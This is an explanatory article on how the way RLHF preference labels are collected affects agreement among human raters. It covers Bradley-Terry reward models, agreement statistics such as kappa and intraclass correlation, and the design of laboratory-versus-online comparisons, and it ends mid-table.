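# How the way preference labels are collected affects agreement among human raters

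## What preference labels are for and what is assumed about the people who give them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs and record which they judge better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those records and use its scores to train the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to large neural networks, using contractors' comparisons of clips of simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF was later applied to language models and is now one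 of several stages in training them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the stage that deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

A preference label is a single record of which output a person judged better, or that they judged the outputs equal. The person is called a rater (papers also say labeller, annotator or participant), and the set of outputs they judge, usually a pair, is called an item. Raters often disagree about the same item, and how much that matters depends on what the training method assumes about raters.

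### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert offers two possible replies. The blunt one says, in effect, that the user will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. A rater reads both and chooses the warmer reply. A preference label stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together.

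When a rater judged two options equal, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them. They discarded pairs the rater could not compare. Some interfaces also ask raters how strong their preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers have often kept only which answer was preferred before fitting the reward model. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternative shown.

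The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the score r. To connect scores to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. Suppose a rater chose a warm reply over a blunt one. If the model scores the warm reply 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the blunt reply 1 point higher, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting shifts the scores toward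 the warm reply.

Once the reward model is ready, training continues without the raters. The system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the system towards answers that score higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of outputs on 33,000 prompts, and then trained against it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any regular habit of those contractors could therefore earn reward on prompts that none of them saw. The paper acknowledges that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences "of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers. Some developers now skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, but this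 method starts from the same human labels, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

### What the Bradley-Terry model takes for granted

Under this formula, each answer to a given prompt has one fixed score, and the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The formula has no term for who the rater is, where they are, or whether they read or heard the answers.

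*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley-Terry formula, with the randomness coming from raters' biases. Each answer has a true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each value and always picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, independently from case to case, the choices across a population of raters follow Bradley-Terry. Sun, Shen and Ton note that the same formula also results if the scores are fixed and the judging itself is noisy.

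Suppose 84% of labels favour a warm reply over a blunt one. Every rater might prefer the warm reply 84% of the time and choose the blunt one otherwise, by mistake or because they waver. Or 84% of people might always want warmth and 16% always want bluntness, in which case nobody has made a mistake. A reward model fitted to one label per rater would come out the same in both cases.

Other formulations relax different assumptions. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives each annotator a separate reward function and adds Bradley-Terry noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cases where a single score fails entirely, including cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. It also cites a proof that, when raters differ, pairwise labels alone are not enough to determine how preferences are distributed among them; raters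 must rank at least three answers.

Models of raters can also represent carelessness in more than one way. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when the better option is obvious. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead describes a variant with a parameter for the rater's commitment, which gives the ordinary formula at 1 and random labels at 0. A rater who sometimes guesses will guess wrong on easy pairs as often as on hard ones, so easy pairs with a known answer can help identify them. A rater who is only less sensitive to the gap between the options will pass most of those checks and add noise on the close calls.

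### Four assumptions about raters

Using pooled labels as a training target involves four assumptions about the people who gave them, and a different observation tests each.

1. Raters would repeat their own answers. The test is to slip the same item into a rater's queue twice and count the matches, which gives intra-rater agreement.
2. Different raters share one target. The test is to give each item to several raters, ideally with repeats, and see whether people who agree with themselves still disagree with each other.
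3. Raters' errors are independent and do not favour one kind of output. The test is to look for patterns in the errors, such as a lean towards longer answers of no better quality.
4. The target does not change with the collection mode, meaning the conditions in which raters see the outputs and give their labels. The test is to put the same items to comparable raters in two modes.

Most preference datasets cannot support the first two tests, because each pair gets one label from one person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for exceptions and found a partial one in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In about 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical material scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Scoring is related to choosing between two answers but is a different task, and a 15-point shift need not reverse a choice.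 Still, this is more variation than a fixed personal score would allow. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, whereas people's preferences change with experience.

The evidence is mixed on whether raters share a target. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had contributed no training data preferred the trained model at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests a good deal of agreement about what to prefer, at least among people hired for the same job. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the instructions are ambiguous. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and they could well give opposite labels to the two replies to the panicking presenter. Repeated items alone would never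 reveal this problem, because each rater would give the same label every time.

The assumption that errors are neutral seems the weakest of the four. Lambert's chapter lists known biases in preference data towards long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user's own views, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. Inconsistent raters can also lean in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, which is a related task, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who contradicted themselves less rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100 on average. Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters does not cancel these errors.

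### The agreement that the assumptions predict

Suppose that in every item one answer really is better, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that raters err independently. Two raters can agree in two ways. Both pick the better answer, with probability p × p, or both pick the worse one, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Hence

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who choose at random (p = 0.5) agree half the time, so the minimum expected agreement is 50% rather than zero. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa account for this. If raters do better than chance, an observed agreement rate a implies that p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)).

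*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) quotes two figures for how often raters agree on preference labels for AI training. Agreement was 73–77% in earlier work on text summaries and 63% in Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless dialogue. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the 63% figure, called it "poor". If raters independently pick the better answer with probability p, then p is about 0.84 at 73% agreement and about 0.755 at 63%. Even the "poor" figure is therefore compatible with raters who find the better answer three times in four.

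Pooling helps a lot if their errors are independent, since a majority vote of three such raters would be right about 85% of the time. But if all three are biased toward long answers, the vote may be no more accurate than one rater, and they will agree more often than the formula predicts.

The calculation treats all items as equally hard, which they are not. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the usual practice of pooling queries from many domains to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Suppose that 46% of the pairs in a dataset are so clear that everyone picks the same answer, and the other 54% are toss-ups. Raters still agree on 73% of items, as before, but the average value of p, the chance of picking the better answer, is now 0.73 instead of 0.84. Liu and colleagues estimated how one-sided preferences were in four public datasets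 and found that most pairs were close calls in three of them and clear in the fourth. Two projects with equally good raters can therefore report different agreement rates because one chose easier pairs.

Liu and colleagues also add effort to the formula. Let η be the share of items that a rater judges with care, flipping a coin on the rest. If that rater's careful choice favours the first answer with probability p, and a fully careful expert's does so with probability pₑ, they agree with probability ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½). With η = 1 and pₑ = p, this reduces to p² + (1 − p)². When both raters guess some of the time, the factor η enters twice. If two raters would agree on 73% of items when careful, but each guesses on one item in four, their agreement falls to 63%. Inattention could therefore account for the whole gap between the two published figures, without any difference in taste or skill,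 though the figures don't show that it did.

### Setting, medium and task size

Raters' working conditions vary in setting and medium, which together make up the collection mode. The setting is where raters work and who supervises them. It may be a laboratory with an experimenter in the building, an online platform where strangers take tasks for pay, or a team that a company manages over weeks or months. The medium is how raters receive outputs, such as text, speech or video, and how they answer, such as with buttons or a slider.

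Task size, or how much a rater has to do, can refer to three quantities. The first is the number of judgements in a session. Broukhim and colleagues asked each rater for 20, while Christiano and colleagues gave contractors several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. The second is the number of options in each judgement. According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, people in early work on language models chose among four completions, and later work moved to pairs. The third is the length of what the rater compares, which was one or two seconds of video in the robot experiments and can be pages of text for a chatbot. A project can increase one of these while reducing another, so "a bigger task" is ambiguous on its own.

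When two collection modes give different labels, there are at least three possible explanations. Raters in one mode may be less consistent because they are tired, hurried or distracted, in which case they would agree with themselves less often when shown the same item again. The modes may have recruited different people, such as students in a laboratory and adults of all ages through a platform, with each group consistent but holding different preferences. Randomly assigning raters from a single pool to the two modes rules this out. Or the mode may have changed the judgement itself, so that the same careful person would choose differently in the other mode.

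Measuring agreement separately within each mode can miss this last possibility. Broukhim and colleagues recruited raters from one online platform and randomly assigned them to read or hear the same chatbot answers. Raters agreed with each other about equally well in both media, with no significant difference in the intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items). But when the researchers averaged the scores of roughly nine raters per answer, text and audio produced the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts, hardly better than chance. Some of this mismatch is noise, since averages of nine scores are still unreliable when two answers are close, and the results matched more often when the researchers counted only the clearer pairs. However, using a statistical model, they also found that the effect of the medium varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance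 would explain, with no overall shift in either direction. This pattern fits the explanation that the medium changed raters' judgements better than the explanation that one group rated carelessly.

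## How to measure agreement and compare it between settings

Raters agree more often on easy items than on hard ones, and more often when they have two options than when they have three. The percentage of items on which they agree therefore depends on the items and the number of options as well as the raters' care. Statisticians have devised several coefficients that correct for some of these influences. According to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, the same set of ratings can be labeled anything from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so a researcher could look for the most flattering one.

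### Percentage agreement and kappa

For two raters, percentage agreement is the number of items on which they gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. With three or more raters, the analyst averages agreement over every pair of raters who labelled the same item. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 gave preference labels for each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and they were unanimous on 57.8% of them. A unanimous item counts as 1 in the average, and a two-to-one split counts as a third, because only one of the three pairs of experts agrees. That gives about 72%, close to the 71.4% in the paper.

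Kappa compares this figure with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, calculates pₑ from how often each rater picks each option. If rater 1 picks the longer answer with frequency a and rater 2 with frequency b, then by chance they would both pick it on a fraction a × b of the items and both pick the shorter one on a fraction (1 − a) × (1 − b), and pₑ is the sum of these two fractions.

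Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs of answers, with one longer and one shorter answer in each pair. In both rows below, they agree on 150 pairs, or 75%.

| How often each rater picks the longer answer | Both pick longer | Both pick shorter | Disagree | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 135 | 15 | 50 | 68% | 0.22 |

In the second row, two raters who ignored the content and independently picked the longer answer 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs. The actual raters agreed on 75%, just 7 points more out of a possible 32. At least one of them chose the shorter answer on 65 pairs, but both chose it on only 15 of those.

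Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely on the same ratings. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, had two people check its test materials. This task is related to preference labelling but not the same. One person accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa was exactly 0 because, with one person accepting everything, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. On another question, the same two people agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements and kappa was 0.985, since the answers were split about evenly. The first sample had almost no bad pairs, so it could not show whether the checkers would have agreed on one, and the kappa of 0 does not mean they were careless.

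For preference labels, kappa also depends on how the analyst defines the two categories. If the analyst randomly renames the outputs in each pair "output 1" and "output 2", the raters in the second row of the table still agree on 75% of pairs. But each name now wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.50. Both values are correct: 0.50 measures how well the raters agree on which output is better, for whatever reason, while 0.22 measures how well they agree beyond their shared preference for longer outputs. The second is more useful to a developer who worries that the labels reflect little besides length.

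Categories must at least refer to the outputs themselves, not their position. Broukhim and colleagues varied which answer came first in their comparison of text and speech. Agreement on the raw "A" and "B" labels was close to zero in both media because raters who preferred the same answer had often recorded different letters.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many raters. It needs the same number of labels on every item, but they can come from different people. The observed agreement is the average over pairs of raters, and the chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each category in the pooled labels. In the study of research reports, pairwise agreement of 71.4% gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, which is "moderate" by a common convention and implies chance agreement of 50%. Kappa varied by subject, from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts, so the same experts would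 show lower agreement in a project with more arts questions.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* also treats the 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well any model could predict the labels. This seems wrong, because both raters make errors, whereas a model could in principle pick the more popular answer every time. If all items were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert picks the more popular answer about 83% of the time, so a model that always picked it would match a single expert's label at that rate. If difficulty varies, this rate changes but never falls below the agreement between raters. The paper's own model scored 65.7%, so it may have had a good deal more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

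### Missing labels, graded answers and ties

Large projects rarely have every rater judge every item, and many ask how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Krippendorff's alpha can deal with both:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The calculation excludes items with a single label but can include items with different numbers of labels. The analyst also chooses how to count disagreement. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, analysts usually square the difference, so a gap of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 1. For ordered grades, one version uses the number of labels that fall between the two grades.

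*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used the ordered version of alpha because its annotators rated on a five-point scale and each saw only some of the items. They rated how similar two AI responses were, a task related to preference labelling but one that doesn't involve judging which response is better. The same people rated similarity of form and similarity of meaning, but alpha was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning.

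Measured agreement depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and may call a pair equal. They choose the same side on 50 pairs, both declare a tie on 8, and choose opposite sides on 12. On the other 30, one picks a side and the other declares a tie. If a tie is a third category, they agree on 58% of pairs. If a tie against a choice earns half credit, agreement is 73%. If the analyst drops every pair with a tie, agreement is 81% on the remaining 62 pairs. Dropping ties removes many of the closest calls, so it overstates agreement on the full set. Counting ties as a category also changes chance agreement, which is 50% for two equally popular categories but 33% for three. For preference labels, it usually makes sense to treat a tie as the midpoint between the two outputs, since a rater who says "equal" is closer to either choice than the two choices are to each other.

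| Measure | Number of raters | Missing labels | Graded answers | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any, averaged over pairs | Uses the pairs of labels that exist | Counts exact matches only | Third category, or half credit |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses items that both labelled | Weighted version gives partial credit | Third category, or midpoint if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | Many | Standard version needs equal numbers of labels per item | Treats grades as unordered | Third category |
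| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Allows them | Allows them | Midpoint, if the analyst treats labels as ordered |
| Intraclass correlation | Any | Allows them, with a suitable model | Best for numerical scores | Two equal scores |

### Intraclass correlation and the value of more raters

When raters give each output a score, say from 1 to 100, the natural measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It starts by splitting the variation in scores into three parts. Some outputs are better than others, and σ²ₒ is the variance that this produces. Some raters are more generous than others, which adds σ²ᵣ. Whatever remains, σ²ₑ, includes lapses of attention and one person's particular liking for one output. For a single rater and for the mean of k raters respectively:

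ICC(1) = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

ICC(k) = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + (σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ) / k)

If the three variances are 30, 20 and 50, a single rater's scores have an ICC of 0.30. Averaging seven raters' scores divides the 70 units of unwanted variance by seven, which raises the ICC to 30 / (30 + 10), or 0.75.

These are "absolute agreement" forms, in which differences in generosity between raters count as error. The "consistency" form leaves out σ²ᵣ and gives 0.375 for the single rater in this example. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a gap between them suggests that some raters score systematically higher than others. Consistency is often enough for preference labels, because a rater who scores both outputs in a pair is equally generous to each, so the effect cancels. It does not cancel if different people score the two outputs.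 Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers often analyze such incomplete designs as though every rater had scored every output.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, set out six forms of the ICC, and later authors extended the list to ten, so a paper that reports "the ICC" without saying which one is hard to interpret. In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) suggest that values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. They apply these bands to the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, and stress that there is no standard for an acceptable value. A low ICC can also mean that the outputs were very alike. If the variance between outputs in the example fell from 30 to 10, the single-rater ICC would drop from 0.30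 to 0.125 with no change in the raters.

The gain from averaging follows the Spearman-Brown formula, in which R₁ is the reliability of one rater and Rₖ that of the mean of k raters:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.56 for the average of three raters, 0.75 for seven, and 0.90 for 21. Broukhim and colleagues report single-rater ICCs of 0.241 and 0.312 for text and speech, with about nine raters per answer. For the averaged ratings, the formula predicts ICCs of 0.74 and 0.81, which match the values they found.

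The formula assumes that the extra raters come from the same pool and that their errors are independent. If all of them overrate long answers, this shared bias is included in the ICC as real variation between outputs, so reliability goes up while the labels remain biased. Koo and Li advise reporting reliability for the type of rating the project will use, whether single or averaged. A developer who trains a reward model on one label per item should therefore report the single-rater value, even if a pilot study with nine raters found much higher reliability for their averaged ratings.

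### Agreement with oneself

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rare measurement of intra-rater agreement on preference labels for AI training. After exclusions, the study had 87 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each supplied questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, along with personal details and recent events. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that drew on this information and one that did not. Participants then compared the two answers on a five-point scale, which ran from one being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Only one participant saw each pair, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

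Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had said "slightly better". The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too unreliable, so they fitted and tested their reward model using only the 291 pairs with strong preferences.

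These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten people. If all 75 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the true interval is probably wider. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be anywhere from 7 points in the opposite direction to 37 points. Strong preferences are plausibly steadier, but this sample does not establish it. Someone choosing at random among the five options would match their original side only 40% of the time, not 50%, because calling the pair equal counted as failing to repeat the choice.

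Low self-agreement limits how far raters can agree with each other. Take a choice between two answers, and let q be the probability that a particular rater picks the first one if asked afresh. That rater repeats a choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaged over raters, and assuming that they do not remember their earlier answers,

agreement with others = agreement with oneself − 2 × Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q between raters on the same item. A variance cannot be negative, so on average raters agree with each other at most as often as they agree with themselves. If a project's raters repeat only 68% of their choices between two answers, two different raters should not match more often than that on the same items.

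The formula also distinguishes between the previous section's two explanations for an 84% majority in favour of a warm reply. If every rater wavers, with the same 84% chance of choosing the warm reply, the variance between raters is zero, and raters agree with themselves and with each other 73% of the time. If raters have fixed but different tastes, they always agree with themselves but agree with each other only 73% of the time. Better working conditions might raise agreement in the first case but would not in the second.

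*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports something like the second case. Its annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low. Although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, the contrast suggests that the annotators had stable but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" meant.

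Self-agreement, like agreement between raters, is a poor estimate of the highest accuracy a model can reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated strong preferences. If those had been simple choices between two answers, a repeat rate of 73.9% would mean that people pick their usual favourite about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the favourite would be right about 85% of the time.

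### A fair comparison of two settings

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters agree less on an online platform than in a laboratory. The two groups must judge the same items, because agreement depends heavily on how close the choices are. Ideally, the developer recruits one pool of people and randomly assigns them to the two settings. Otherwise, a difference in agreement may come from who signed up. The existing comparison of laboratory, Prolific and Mechanical Turk raters, covered in the next section, has this problem. A comparison without random assignment can still help someone choose between two existing workforces, but it cannot show that the setting caused the difference.

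Pay and instructions should also be the same across settings. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) showed how much instructions can affect agreement, though it used ratings of chatbot replies, not preference labels. Six pairs of researchers each wrote guidelines for scoring the same replies on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. They started from identical one-line definitions, but one pair came to judge information content by how specific a reply was, and another by its length and factual correctness. Crowdworkers then rated 400 replies using the guidelines. Among workers using four of the six sets of guidelines, average kappa for humanlikeness was 0.37 between workers with the same guidelines and 0.22 between those with different ones. For appropriateness, which all the researchers had understood in much the same way, the averages were 0.42 and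 0.38.

This result also bears on what to measure. Agreement within each setting can hide a difference in preferences, as it did for text and speech, so the developer should also pair each laboratory rater with online raters and calculate how often they match. For a choice between two answers, if a share a of laboratory raters and a share b of online raters pick the first answer, then

average agreement within settings − agreement across settings = (a − b)²

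If 80% of laboratory raters prefer the first answer and 80% of online raters prefer the second, agreement is 68% within each setting and 32% across settings.

Hidden repeats help show whether lower agreement in one setting comes from careless raters or from raters who want different things. The developer might show each rater a tenth of the items twice, well apart and with the outputs in reverse order the second time. Without the reversal, a rater who always picks the first output would look perfectly consistent.

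Another option is to have the same raters work in both settings. This removes differences between raters, but they may remember items or improve with practice, so half should start in each setting and nobody should see all the items in both. In *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) recommend an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for repeated answers to health questionnaires, but they caution that it assumes people respond in the same way each time and that comparing two modes may need a different formula.

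The rules for excluding raters need to be the same in both settings. If an attention check removes a third of online raters but nobody in the laboratory, the groups are no longer comparable, even if raters were assigned at random. Broukhim and colleagues reported that 13.2% of listeners and 9.4% of readers failed their attention check, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The safest course is to publish the results both with and without the excluded raters.

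The analysis has to account for the same raters and items appearing many times. Twenty labels from one impatient person are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about online raters. Broukhim and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much individual raters and items vary before comparing the two groups. They also ran permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data into two artificial groups of the original sizes and check how often those groups differ as much as the real ones. A shuffle used to compare settings should keep all of each rater's labels together. Broukhim and colleagues resampled only the items to calculate their confidence intervals, so the intervals may understate how much the results would change with new raters.

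All of these choices are best made before seeing the data. In the same study, agreement on the 1–100 scores was higher for speech, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.315 against 0.228 for text, but agreement on the three-way choices between one answer, the other and a tie was higher for text, at 0.217 against 0.157. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a researcher who chose the measure after seeing these results could have picked the one that favoured their preferred medium.

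### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose raters really do agree on 73% of items in a laboratory and 68% online. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed in each setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.73 and p₂ = 0.68, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4147 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 comparisons per setting. Each comparison is one item on which two raters either match or don't, and the formula treats all comparisons as independent. Detecting a gap of 10 points, such as that between 73% and 63%, would take about 340 comparisons per setting, and detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take more than 5,000.

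Real projects have to adjust these numbers. If results come in groups of 20 that share a rater, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size nearly doubles to about 2,500. Adding raters to the same item helps less than the number of pairs suggests, because three raters make three pairs but the pairs share raters. Using the same items in both settings reduces the number needed, because the analyst can compare the settings item by item, which removes differences in item difficulty.

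Many studies are much smaller than this, and their null results are easy to misread. With 200 comparisons per setting, agreement of 73% in the laboratory and 68% online gives a p-value of about 0.27. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points higher online to 14 points higher in the laboratory, so the data are compatible with no difference or a very large one. If the true gap were 5 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 80% of the time.

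The same caution applies to comparing text with speech. Broukhim and colleagues found a difference between the two single-rater ICCs, with a p-value of 0.094. Judging by the separate confidence intervals, the true ICC could plausibly be anywhere from slightly higher for text to about 0.17 higher for speech, so the result is weak evidence that people agree equally well in both media.

To show that two settings are equivalent, the researcher has to start from the hypothesis that they differ by an amount that matters and test whether the data reject it. This requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. One way to choose it is to work out what a loss of agreement would mean for the labels. Under the simple model of the previous section, a fall from 73% to 68% means that a rater's chance of picking the better answer drops from 0.84 to 0.80. If the developer can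 accept that drop, the margin is 5 points. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that online agreement is lower by at least 5 points and one against the hypothesis that it is higher by at least 5. Both tests must reject their hypotheses. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

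Suppose agreement is 73% in the laboratory and 72% online. With 1,350 independent comparisons per setting, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +4 points, so the settings are equivalent by the stated standard. With 200 per setting, it runs from about −6 to +8, which establishes neither equivalence nor a difference. If agreement is truly 73% in both settings, a researcher needs about 1,350 comparisons per setting for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, roughly as many as it takes to detect a 5-point difference. The same kind of test should cover agreement across settings.

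A developer who plans to move from a laboratory to a cheaper platform may need to show only that the new labels are not much worse, and one of the two tests is enough for that. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure of this kind to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. The procedure leaves out one human at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining humans about as well as the omitted person did, with an allowance, ε, because human labels cost more. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half the humans, after a correction for running several tests. The same procedure could compare an online rater with a panel of laboratory raters. Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three annotators and only 50 to 100 items, but with a sample that small, a rater who is only as good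 as the panel would probably pass only if ε were much larger than 5 points.

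## Choosing between a laboratory and an online platform

Nobody appears to have compared laboratory and online raters on preference labels for training an AI system. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, reviewed how researchers gather such labels and knew of no study that compared in-person and remote work. The closest evidence comes from a small experiment on animated videos and a longer tradition of speech-quality testing.

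### What each setting offers

In a laboratory, every rater can use the same screen and headphones in the same quiet room, and an experimenter can notice when someone has misread the instructions or is looking at a phone. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that misunderstandings are easier to correct in person. This matters when people judge an AI system's behaviour, because at first they may not know what the system is meant to do. But somebody has to recruit, schedule and supervise each rater, and the pool is usually limited to people who live nearby.

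Online platforms reach far more people than laboratories do. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) gathered about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people in 46 countries to train simulated walking figures. At 45 judgements an hour, the pace of the video experiment described below, a single laboratory seat would need about three years of 40-hour weeks to match that. Online work also costs less. In *Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020) proposed using online workers to judge text summaries because evaluating large text collections in a laboratory is expensive and takes a lot of organisation.

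Developers who use an online platform give up control over the raters' surroundings. Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021), in *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, list background noise, uncalibrated equipment, multitasking and uncooperative raters as problems. It is less clear how much these harm the data. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe the evidence from online surveys as mixed: respondents do get distracted, but their answers are not always worse.

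### An experiment in three settings

*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether the setting changes people's preferences. Raters watched pairs of ten-second clips of an animated character speaking. The speech was the same in both clips, but the gestures came from different versions of a neural network, one that used only the sound of the speech and one that also used its meaning. Raters chose the clip with the more human-like movements or said that the two were equal. This is very close to preference labelling, since people compared two outputs of AI models and picked one. The main differences are that the answers were not used to train a reward model and that raters had a single, fairly narrow criterion.

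The researchers recruited 24 people for a laboratory in Stockholm, 24 on Prolific and 24 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The laboratory raters all used the same laptop in the same room, with a researcher present throughout. After five practice trials, each rater judged 15 real pairs from a pool of 28 and answered six attention checks, which are questions with a known right answer. All three groups used the same 24 sequences of trials.

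| | Laboratory | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 28 | 28 | 41 |
| Higher education | 96% | 96% | 58% |
| Current students | 66% | 46% | 0% |
| Nationalities | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Reward | Cinema ticket worth about $9 | $3.90 plus a $5.50 bonus | $3.90 plus a $5.50 bonus |

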